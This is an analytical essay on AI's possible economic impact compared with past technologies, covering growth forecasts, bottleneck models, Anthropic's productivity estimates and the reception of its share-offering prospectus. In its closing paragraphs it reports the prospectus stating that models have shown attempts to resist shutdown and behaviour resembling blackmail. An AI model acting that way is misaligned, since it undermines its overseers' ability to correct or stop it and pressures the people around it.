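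Even so, the estimate fits what happened to the railway and fiber investors. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his work, suggests that part of the internet share bubble may have come from investors overestimating how much of the benefit the new companies could keep.

Applying the 2.2 percent average to AI gives a rough idea of the profits involved. If AI raised the world's $120 trillion of yearly output by 10 percent, the gain would be $12 trillion a year, and 2.2 percent of that is $264 billion. All the companies developing and applying AI would share this profit. If Anthropic took a tenth of it, it would earn about $26 billion a year. That would make it an excellent business, but the profit would be small compared with the $1.2 trillion that a tenth of the yearly gain is worth. If companies kept 10 percent of the gain instead of 2.2 percent,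 Anthropic's tenth would be $120 billion. Investors in Anthropic are therefore betting at least as much on how much of the gain AI companies keep as on growth.

### What AI would have to do

The table shows how much AI would have to add to yearly growth in output per worker to match the other technologies' total effects within twenty years. The electricity row includes everything else that changed after 1919, and the computing row covers only the surge after 1995.

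| Technology | Added to yearly growth | Period | Total gain | AI would have to add, for 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam, Britain | 0.2 to 0.4 points | 1830–1910 | 22–28% | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Electricity, United States | 0.8 points | 1919–1957 | About 35% | 1.5 points |
| Computing and the internet, United States | 1.3 points | 1995–2004 | About 13% | 0.6 points |

The internet's contribution to growth is the easiest of these for AI to exceed, if one counts only the productivity surge. If US output per hour would otherwise grow by 1.5 percent a year, AI would have to raise this to just over 2 percent and keep it there for twenty years. Including computing's contribution since 1974 would more than double the internet's total.

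To match electricity, AI would have to raise growth to about 3 percent for twenty years. The United States came close to that rate between 1995 and 2004, but for only half as long. Over forty years, AI would need to add only 0.8 percentage points to growth each year, and many people might hardly notice the change as it happened.

Industrialization is much harder to beat, because it replaced very slow growth with faster growth that has lasted two centuries. Income per person grows tenfold in about 155 years at 1.5 percent a year and in 40 years at 6 percent. To do in one working lifetime what industrialization did in two hundred years, AI would have to raise growth in income per person to around 6 percent a year and hold it there for forty years, which no rich country has ever done. At the 10 to 20 percent a year that Amodei has suggested, income per person would grow tenfold in 13 to 24 years.

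Reuters's sentence could refer to either the percentage-point increase in growth or the proportional one. British growth per head rose from roughly 0.35 percent a year to 1.25 percent during industrialization, an increase of 0.9 points. On the more modest reading, if AI permanently added one point to growth in the rich countries, its effect would be slightly larger than industrialization's was in Britain. But in proportion, British growth more than tripled, and the same proportional increase would raise world growth from 3 percent a year to more than 10 percent.

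The length of the delay also matters to investors. Steam had its peak effect about 80 years after Watt's patent, electricity about 40 years after the first power stations, and computing about 25 years after the microprocessor. Counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a delay as long as computing's would end around 2047, but half of Anthropic's commitments fall due before the end of 2030.

However, a company can earn revenue from a new technology long before the technology raises productivity. Edison's customers paid for electricity for almost forty years before it did much for factory output. Anthropic's customers could likewise pay for Claude during the dip in the J-curve, while they are still learning to use it, but only if they expect gains and can afford to wait for them.

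## What economists forecast and measure for AI

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from adding less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to raising total growth to 30 percent a year. Much of this gap remains even among people who agree on how capable the models will become.

### Acemoglu's estimate and its successors

In the best-known low estimate, from 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity over ten years. He estimated that AI could help with about 20 percent of US work, measured by value, and that businesses would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of that work within ten years. AI would save them 27 percent of their labor costs on those tasks, and labor made up about 57 percent of the tasks' cost. Multiplying these four numbers gives a gain of roughly 0.7 percent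 over the decade.

The 27 percent came from experiments with early chatbots, and Acemoglu left faster scientific discovery out of the calculation. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reuses his method with newer data. In its experiment, consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with the help of language models, and each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. People with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. Five more years of 8 percent cuts would raise that ratio to about 2.75, which the paper uses to estimate a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years.

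The paper's total of 20 percent looks too high. It seems to come from using the 175 percent rise in productivity, but Acemoglu's method requires the cost saving, which is 64 percent when a worker becomes 2.75 times as productive. Using the cost saving gives about 7 percent. That is still ten times Acemoglu's figure, mostly because the paper assumes that businesses will use AI for all the suitable work instead of 23 percent of it.

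The estimates that institutions published in 2025 differed almost as much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to raise US output by 1.5 percent in total by 2035. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in the countries most exposed to it. At 1.3 points a year, output per hour would be about 14 percent higher after ten years than without AI.

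### A survey that assumes very capable AI

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger's team also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast US growth twice, first on their own view of how AI would develop and then assuming "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, which is close to what Anthropic calls powerful AI, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

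| Median forecast of yearly US economic growth | Late 2020s | Late 2040s | Late 2020s, rapid AI progress | Late 2040s, rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even the ordinary forecasts are fairly optimistic. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues checked put economic growth in the late 2020s at 1.9 to 2.1 percent. But no median forecast comes near the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei has suggested. Individual forecasters were much less sure than the medians imply, and the typical economist gave a range of 1 to 7 percent for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress.

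The economists' forecasts would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 with rapid progress than without that assumption. They also expected fewer people to be working or looking for work, 55 percent of adults instead of 58.3 percent, so output per worker would be about 33 percent higher. That is very close to the 35 percent gain after 1919 that sets an upper limit on electricity's contribution. The AI experts' numbers imply an economy about 50 percent larger. So if Anthropic does build what it describes, economists expect something like another electricity, and AI experts expect more. (The economists gave rapid progress only a 14 percent chance.)

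Karger and colleagues found that economists and AI experts gave nearly the same chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, 61 and 62 percent, and that most of the disagreement about the long run concerned how highly capable AI would affect the economy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead attributes the wide range of forecasts mostly to AI researchers expecting human-level AI while most economists don't.

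Some of the forecasts about the technology already look too cautious. The survey's "slow" scenario for 2030 has AI completing half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and economists gave it a 39 percent chance. In November 2026 METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models could complete half of its tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's tasks have checkable answers, unlike many freelance jobs, and the scenario also covers robots. Still, the models seem to have passed the software part of the slow scenario more than three years early.

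The economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why such capable AI would add so little to growth. Some pointed to industries where human labor would still limit output.

### A formula for bottlenecks

Suppose AI makes some of the economy's tasks free, and those tasks used to account for a share s of all costs. Output then rises at most by the factor

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero it can't at all. The formula applies only when σ is below 1, which means that production can't do without any of the tasks entirely.

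In a hypothetical building inspection firm of 100 people, 50 visit sites, 50 write reports, and every report needs one visit. If AI writes the reports for free, the writers can start visiting sites too, and the firm doubles its output. The formula also gives a limit of 2 when s = 0.5 and σ = 0. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 4, because the firm can use plenty of free analysis to get more out of each visit. But if the writers can't do site visits and leave, output at σ = 0 doesn't rise.

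The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they calculate that if AI did all cognitive work with infinite productivity, output would rise by a little under a fifth. This assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, and they estimate that cognitive work is a third of the economy. If software, about 2 percent of the economy, became free, output would rise by 1 or 2 percent.

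These gains are so small partly because Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of other work fixed, so the lawyers and programmers in effect stop working. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were worth as much there as before, the first gain would be 78 percent instead of 19.

| Share of tasks that AI makes free, by cost | Output multiplies by, if freed workers do nothing else | Output multiplies by, if they move to the remaining tasks |
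| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| One-half | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

(The table uses σ = 0.3. The right-hand column is a ceiling, since AI isn't free and a tax lawyer may make a poor electrician.)

Whether Reuters's comparison comes true could depend on the choice of column. A gain of 19 percent would exceed the 13 percent gain from the 1995–2004 computing surge but not the gain from electricity, while 78 percent would far exceed both. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from Jones's newest article, in which AI replaces half the economy's inputs and output rises by only 19 percent. The middle column's method gives the same result with σ at 0.2. Moving the freed inputs to other tasks would more than double output.

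Jones and Tonetti have some evidence that σ is low. When σ is below 1, a task that becomes very cheap ends up with a smaller share of spending, even though people do far more of it. Computers fit this pattern, since their share of business income rose to about 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about 3 percent, while computing power grew enormously. If AI follows computers, the world may eventually spend a smaller share of its income on AI while using it for almost everything, which matters to anyone who values Anthropic by the wages AI could replace.

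### How fast the weak links disappear

The static calculation leaves out the possibility that AI will keep taking over tasks. In the right-hand column of the table, raising the share of tasks AI does from half to 90 percent multiplies output by another ten. Inventions also improve machines, which makes it profitable to automate more tasks, and the added output pays for more research.

Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in a simulation. In their slower version, machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people, as they have in US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had never sped up. In the faster version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040, and before 2060 incomes become infinite unless some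 essential tasks always need people. (No economy can have infinite income. The result means that nothing in the model slows growth down.)

The US economy isn't on the faster path so far. That simulation starts with 4.2 percent growth, but actual growth averaged 2.4 percent a year between 2021 and 2025.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says he believes AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 "much more" than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. He suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same for a while longer. He argues that faster growth first requires removing the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

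Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects that to happen much sooner. He predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because he expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. The remaining weak links, such as energy, would then mostly not involve human labor. He accepts the model's basic logic and says nearly all of his disagreement is about when such robots will arrive. His main evidence is METR's measurements, which are largely of software tasks, and he asserts that the same pattern holds for physical ones.

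In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve all tasks in fixed proportions. He argues that inventors will instead concentrate on bottlenecks that hold back a large part of the economy, because removing them is very profitable. He also argues that AI research can speed up further AI research, and that companies can add digital workers far faster than a population grows. These are good objections, though he admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one such model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

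Epoch AI's simulator, *GATE* (2025), links how much computing goes into AI, how many tasks AI can then do, and how the extra output funds more investment and invention. When AI can do most work, including research, each round of investment can fund a larger one, and growth can rise far above historical rates. Users choose the assumptions, so a run can show that they lead to explosive growth but not that they are likely. Jones and Tonetti say that *GATE* and similar work highlight "theoretical possibilities", whereas they fit their own model to industry data. Those data end in 2023 at the latest, so they can't show whether AI will break with the past either.

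Karger and colleagues cite a more cautious case for explosive growth by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor. Growth on that timeline could come decades after most of Anthropic's computing bills are due.

### US productivity in late 2026

US productivity was growing faster than in the 2010s, but it isn't clear why. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate, so output per hour rose about 0.9 percent within the quarter. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity outside farming rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The yearly figure is more reliable because quarterly figures can vary a lot.

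Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year, so growth has since risen by about 0.6 percentage points. If AI caused the whole increase and sustained it for twenty years, the total gain would match that from the computing surge, but not that from electricity.

AI may not have caused all of this productivity growth. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mainly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. That cycle began at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the early part. The revision was nearly three times the yearly effect that Acemoglu forecast, so an effect as small as his could be real but undetectable in these statistics. Syverson concludes that it is too early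 to be certain whether AI is affecting economy-wide productivity at all.

An effect of 5 points a year would be much easier to detect. The figures through September 2026 show no take-off in measured US output, but they don't rule out a later one.

### Studies of workers and firms

More detailed studies can find effects that national statistics hide. The ones that Karger and colleagues review mostly concern jobs, and they conflict.

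Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen compared US employment across occupations after generative AI became widespread. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while older workers saw little effect. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, possibly because firms were employing fewer but more experienced people.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no steeper at firms that had adopted generative AI than at firms that had not. That makes it hard to attribute the Danish decline to AI. Another cause, such as weaker demand for the services these occupations provide, may have affected both groups of firms. A US study by Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable.

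Whether AI helps workers or replaces them may matter more than how exposed they are to it. The economist Christos Makridis separated US sectors in which AI mostly complements people, such as marketing and financial analysis, from those in which it can do tasks more independently, such as basic data processing. In the first group, employment rose by about 3.6 percent for each standard deviation of additional exposure. That is roughly the difference between an average sector and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others. In the second group, employment didn't change significantly, but wages grew more slowly. Employment may have risen in the first group because AI made work cheaper and firms sold more of it, or because sectors that were already growing adopted AI more readily.

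Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* treats even the best of these findings as weak signals because firms adopted the current models so recently. The models also change quickly, so a study published in 2026 may describe the effects of a model that customers have already stopped using.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's own economic research points to much smaller effects than its prospectus predicts. In November 2025, the company had Claude read 100,000 real conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken with and without AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* reports that tasks of about 90 minutes went roughly 80 percent faster. Across the US economy, gains like these could raise annual productivity growth by up to 1.8 percentage points for ten years.

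Claude saw only the conversation, not the work users did afterward. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and the user then spends half an hour checking the answer, the saving falls from 80 percent to 47 percent. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that it had previously "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and it began surveying users in April 2026. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the savings may not extend to the rest of their jobs.

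In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how often Claude succeeded, again by having Claude rate anonymized transcripts. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that accounting for failures reduced the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year. The estimate fell further when Anthropic allowed for tasks that AI can't speed up, which Jones calls weak links. Anthropic had warned in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* that such tasks might limit growth.

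An extra 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make output per hour 10 to 13 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. That is roughly what the 1995–2004 surge added, and much less than electricity added. The estimate doesn't contradict the prospectus, because it assumes models no better than those of late 2025 and leaves out new inventions. But Anthropic's larger claim then depends almost entirely on what future models can do.

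Results could improve somewhat even without new models. In the conversations Anthropic studied, Claude's estimated success rate fell to 50 percent at tasks of about 3.5 hours when it worked without a person guiding it. In chats, where users could correct it, the rate didn't fall that low until tasks reached about 19 hours. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and succeeded more often. Learning to use a model well evidently takes time, which supports the view that adoption will be slow.

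### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most influential case that the economy will absorb AI gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and reject the idea of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant.

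They distinguish between inventing a technology, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the law firms that have to be persuaded to use it. A better model can arrive in a few months, but the firm still has to learn which answers it can trust, redesign its junior lawyers' work, and decide who is responsible for a mistake. Some of that learning comes only from real cases, and faster chips don't shorten the time courts take to decide them.

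Reliability is a large part of the problem. An AI agent that gets each step of a job right 95 percent of the time will get all of a twenty-step job right only 36 percent of the time, so somebody has to check the whole job. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time, which still isn't good enough for payroll or prescriptions. In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and several coauthors proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability had lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). A model can therefore score very well on a test and still need almost as much supervision from a company as before.

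The thesis fits most of the economic evidence from 2026. Productivity growth was good but not extraordinary, the mix of occupations had hardly changed, and Anthropic's large corporate customers still spent less than 0.1% of their budgets on its services.

METR's results are harder to reconcile with decades of gradual change. The length of task that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, far faster than steam engines or electric motors ever improved. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this is progress in invention, which they already expected to be fast. That answer is fair for hospitals but less convincing for software companies, which have adopted coding agents within months and supply a good part of Anthropic's revenue. Customers can also reach Claude over their existing internet connections, whereas factory owners had to rewire or rebuild to use electric motors.

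*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that doesn't affect how quickly a hospital changes its procedures. A better objection is that AI might do some of the work of adoption itself. A capable agent could rewrite a company's old software, test the result and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. If agents can do this reliably, the lag after electricity's invention is a poor guide to how long AI will take. Legal and physical delays would remain, so the first large gains would probably come in industries with few of either.

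## How commentators received the claim

In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, the economist Paul Kedrosky (2026) called the October filing a "Rorschach test" in which optimists and pessimists saw their own hopes and fears. Few of the writers who responded at length denied that AI could transform the economy. They argued more about whether Anthropic would profit, whether the change would be good for people, and whether a company should sell shares on such a promise.

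Some of these objections contradict each other, so readers can't add them together. If AI turns out to be nearly useless, investors will lose a lot of money, but nobody needs to worry much about Claude replacing workers or helping someone make a pathogen. People who fear a catastrophe have to believe most of what Anthropic tells investors about its technology.

### Whether AI is changing the economy

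The technology writer Ed Zitron (2026), in *Exit Liquidity*, disputes the claimed transformation. He cites a finding by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that revenue per worker and profit margins were rising at seven giant US technology companies but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Slok concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Zitron argues that four years after ChatGPT appeared, AI should be measurably benefiting the businesses that buy it.

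Zitron expects defenders to answer that companies haven't finished fitting AI into their work, and he accuses them of constantly changing the standard for judging AI. He has a point, since defenders can use the J-curve to excuse disappointing numbers for a very long time.

Flat profit margins are weak evidence against AI, because competition could keep them flat even if AI worked well. Suppose ten workers write 100 reports and sell them for $10 each. With AI they write 125, but rivals who also use AI force the price down to $8. Revenue is still $100 per worker, and customers get the whole gain. Companies also spend too little on Anthropic for it to affect their margins much yet. Its Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their expenses on it in the third quarter, so even if each dollar saved them three, their margins would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

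Slok also saw no sign of AI in the productivity statistics, which is better evidence for Zitron's view because those statistics adjust for prices. US output per hour was growing somewhat faster in 2026 than in the 2010s, but nobody had shown that AI was the reason.

Other writers accepted that AI would transform the economy but expected this to happen more slowly than Amodei does. Parekh (2026), in *‘Not So Fast’ in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic & the AI Economy*, reported a calculation by an economist at the London School of Economics. Doubling the economy in fifteen years would be extraordinary, but it requires growth of less than 5 percent a year, under half the lowest rate Amodei has suggested. In the United States, which has been growing by about 2.4 percent a year, such a doubling would leave the economy around 40 percent larger than it would otherwise be. That is slightly above the upper limit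 of 35 percent for electricity, so part of Reuters's comparison could come true at growth rates far below Amodei's.

The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *The end of the beginning*, was more sympathetic to Anthropic. He compared its offering with those of Apple in 1980, Amazon in 1997 and Google in 2004, when each company had shown little of what it would become. He thought Claude was only Anthropic's Apple II. He wrote that anyone who thinks the finish line is in sight is fooling themselves, and he expected useful robots to need decades of refinement.

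Sloan chose three companies that survived, but many others went public and then disappeared. His timetable is also a poor fit for Anthropic's bills, half of which fall due before the end of 2030.

### Whether Anthropic has to win alone

Gruber thought Reuters had understated the claim. He thought investors had to believe that Anthropic alone, rather than AI as a field, would change the world more than electricity did. The offering made no sense to him if Anthropic was a peer of OpenAI, Google and Meta. He thought it made sense only to people who believed the company was about to build a "godlike super intelligence" that would take over the world, and he compared that belief to waiting for the rapture.

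Gruber based this on the Reuters article, whose opening sentence is about AI in general. The filing later partly supported him, because Anthropic told investors that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. But a company can need to keep up with its rivals without needing to be the only one that succeeds.

Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, expects AI to support more than one large company because it needs an enormous amount of capital. Companies with strong network effects and little need for capital tend to dominate their markets, but where growth takes a lot of capital, several large companies can share the business, as three do in cloud computing.

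Hobart also explains how Anthropic could keep growing in a shared market. An engineer who uses Claude Code to build a tool for sorting email pays for the tokens that write the program. If the finished tool sends every message to Claude, Anthropic keeps earning money for as long as people use the tool. Hobart's argument answers Gruber well, but DeLong worried that AI companies would end up earning as little as airlines, which also need a lot of capital and share their market.

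### Whether the company was profitable

Gruber's other objection, which is easier to check, concerned Anthropic's profitability. On September 30 he wrote that anyone who believed the company was profitable was "as crazy as they are". He predicted that it would feed reporters stories about being profitable, using accounting methods it wouldn't define, but would never make the claim in writing.

Less than four weeks later, the October filing reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026. Investors who buy shares can sue if the filing is misleading. The third quarter, which ended on the day Gruber published, had an operating loss of $567 million.

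He also claimed that revenue was growing quickly because Anthropic was selling computing at a loss. Parekh went through the filing with the investor Ram Ahluwalia, who worked out the costs behind each $100 of revenue.

| Cost per $100 of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | $88 | $15 |
| Research and development, including training | $159 | $60 |
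| Sales, marketing and administration | $37 | $29 |
| Total | $284 | $104 |

Gruber's description fits early 2025 fairly well. For every $100 that customers paid, Anthropic spent $88 serving them. That figure excludes computing for free users and fees to cloud companies, which Anthropic counts as sales and marketing. Including those costs could easily have produced a loss.

By 2026 the description no longer fitted. Even if one treats the entire sales and marketing budget, $23, as a cost of serving customers, about $62 of each $100 was left to pay for research and administration. (This is close to the margin in the low 60s that some analysts prefer to the 85 percent in Anthropic's accounts.)

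Zitron calls the second-quarter profit irrelevant, even if it is accurate, because Anthropic has since taken on so many obligations that it is "a completely different company". He counts over $430 billion in obligations that can't be canceled. He also accuses Anthropic of "intentionally misleading investors at a scale unseen in the history of IPOs".

The first part of Zitron's argument is strong. Kedrosky, whom he quotes, likewise thinks the filing describes "Anthropic 1.0, not 2.0", and that the business is about to need far more capital. Anthropic's computing costs were already growing faster than its revenue in the third quarter. The charge of deceit is much weaker, because Anthropic disclosed the obligations in the prospectus and Zitron says it has admitted them.

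Anthropic's own adjusted figures give critics of its accounting a stronger argument. The company made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026 by those figures, according to a report in The Register quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). It lost $693 million under standard rules. Anthropic also counts everything customers pay through the cloud marketplaces as its own revenue. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost. A rival that recorded only the $80 would report less revenue but the same profit.

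Kedrosky called Anthropic "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig" because it earned $1.1 billion in interest on its cash during the first half of the year, more than it lost on its operations. That interest will shrink as Anthropic spends the cash. He also reported that more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, which means Anthropic has to keep replacing the models that earn most of its revenue.

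Mowshowitz thought the headline losses made a strong company look weak, and he pointed out that the notes behind the fair-value charge had in effect already converted into shares. His account of the past is the better one, but the cash Anthropic held in June is weak evidence of whether it can pay its bills in 2029.

Kedrosky also called the filing a test of reading ability that many people failed. Even Damodaran, a specialist, seems to have made a mistake. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), he put the first-half operating loss at more than $8 billion, which is roughly the net loss minus the fair-value charge and about twelve times the actual operating loss.

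### What the price assumes

Damodaran still valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收* (2026), a Chinese report on his post. He estimated the size of the future AI market and Anthropic's share of it, and concluded that the company's yearly revenue could approach $1 trillion within ten years. His worst case for 2036 was revenue of $200 billion, and his best was $1.5 trillion.

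Twelve days earlier, the research firm New Constructs had said the company might be worth $144 billion, about a tenth as much. It called the sale the most ridiculous IPO of 2026 and calculated that a price of $2 trillion would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*).

In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (2026), Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings also worked backward from the price. They assumed that investors want a return of 10 percent a year, so a company worth $2 trillion now would have to be worth about $3.2 trillion in 2031. At 21.3 times profit, the usual price for a large technology company, it would need a yearly profit of about $150 billion. They also assumed that it would keep 23.7 cents of each dollar of revenue after tax.

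They conclude that Anthropic would need $519 billion of revenue in 2031, more than twice what Meta makes today. But their stated assumptions give about $640 billion, and the $519 billion figure corresponds to a starting price nearer $1.6 trillion. By November 10, Anthropic was aiming for a price of at most $1.4 trillion, which would require about $450 billion of revenue in 2031.

That sum is less than half a percent of the world's current output, so Anthropic could earn it without AI changing the economy more than electricity did. But the company would have to more than double its own 2028 revenue forecast in three years. Bernstein and Cummings find this unrealistic and dispute the share price, but say that their worries about a bubble should not detract from AI's potential to transform the economy.

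In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion*, the finance scholar Ludovic Phalippou (2026) rejects valuations of the company based on forecasts. He argues that even if forecasters do the mathematics perfectly, the answer depends on inputs that nobody knows for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago. His own valuation, made without a model, is "under $1 billion". That figure is hard to take literally because Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, but Damodaran's range of revenues supports his point that the inputs are unknown.

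Azhar (2026), in *What Anthropic is really listing*, makes a much more ambitious case for the shares. He says 92 percent of the value of the S&P 500 now lies in intangible assets such as software, patents, brands and data. An AI that can create these could compete for nearly all of that value without robots, he argues, and AI companies might collect a "permanent tithe" from the economy. As evidence, he shows that share prices in an industry moved when Anthropic announced a product for it.

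Anthropic makes a similar argument about labor. Parekh reports that in the filing, Anthropic describes its opportunity as expanding the work of the world's knowledge workers, which it values at more than $40 trillion in 2025. The Journal had earlier reported a figure of $30 trillion.

Azhar's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. If Anthropic released a legal tool and the shares of legal publishers fell by $10 billion, investors would evidently expect the publishers to earn less, but the savings could go to law firms and their clients instead of Anthropic. In addition, many intangible assets are valuable because they are hard to copy. If Claude makes good software cheap to write, existing software loses value, but Anthropic doesn't automatically receive what the owners of that software lose.

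### Whether the change will be good

Turner wrote that on some days he believes Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology, until he reads something like Anthropic's prospectus. He was struck by the range of what investors must accept: that AI could cure diseases and help make biological weapons, and could strengthen both democratic and authoritarian governments. He took the founders' remark about the incentives of a for-profit company to mean that ordinary commercial incentives are almost certainly not enough to manage the consequences.

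The passages are good evidence of how Anthropic presents itself, which is all that Turner's title claims, but they can't show that the company is right. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI will be both useful and dangerous, because their thesis is mostly about how slowly a technology spreads. Coal companies and carmakers also harmed people who weren't their customers, and governments responded with taxes, safety rules and lawsuits. AI would need different remedies only if it moved too fast for those or caused irreversible harm, which is what the founders fear.

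In an essay for The New Yorker, Lepore compared the prospectus with one from 1833. John Adolphus Etzler, a German engineer who had moved to the United States, published a book in Pittsburgh that promised everyone a paradise in which machines powered by the sun, wind and sea would do all the work and people would live much longer. He said he would show how to create it within ten years, and readers could buy a share for $20.

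In the 1840s, Etzler and his followers raised enough money to try this in Venezuela, relying on an automatic machine that did not yet exist. Dozens died of disease or hunger or needed hospital treatment for malnutrition. Etzler disappeared soon after the project failed.

Lepore grants that Anthropic, unlike Etzler, has technology that works, and she considers it the most ethically careful of the big AI companies. But she finds their offers strikingly similar, since both invite people to invest in the possibility of paradise. The comparison is probably most useful as a warning about buying shares. Etzler was right that people would get a lot of power from the sun and the wind, which now generate more than a seventh of the world's electricity, but this did not benefit the people who paid him $20.

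Lepore draws her other objection from Henry David Thoreau's 1843 review of Etzler's book. Thoreau mocked the plan to improve on everything in nature and doubted that faster machines would make people happier. He asked how much horsepower love would amount to. Lepore thinks Anthropic overlooks the same concern. She also complains that the company says AI can strengthen democracy without properly explaining how.

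Nobody could answer Thoreau's argument with a growth forecast. But the prospectus also promises treatments for diseases, and parents whose child survives because of one would care little about his argument.

Mowshowitz worries about existential risk, a bigger danger than disappointment. He complained that the prospectus mentions this risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which avoids saying who might cause it, and that it treats most problems of controlling AI as routine. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company, so it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

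Hobart also quotes a stronger passage, in which Anthropic says that models, including its own, have shown "attempts to resist shutdown" and behavior resembling blackmail. But an investor could still read this as a product defect and not ask what a far more capable model with the same tendencies might do.

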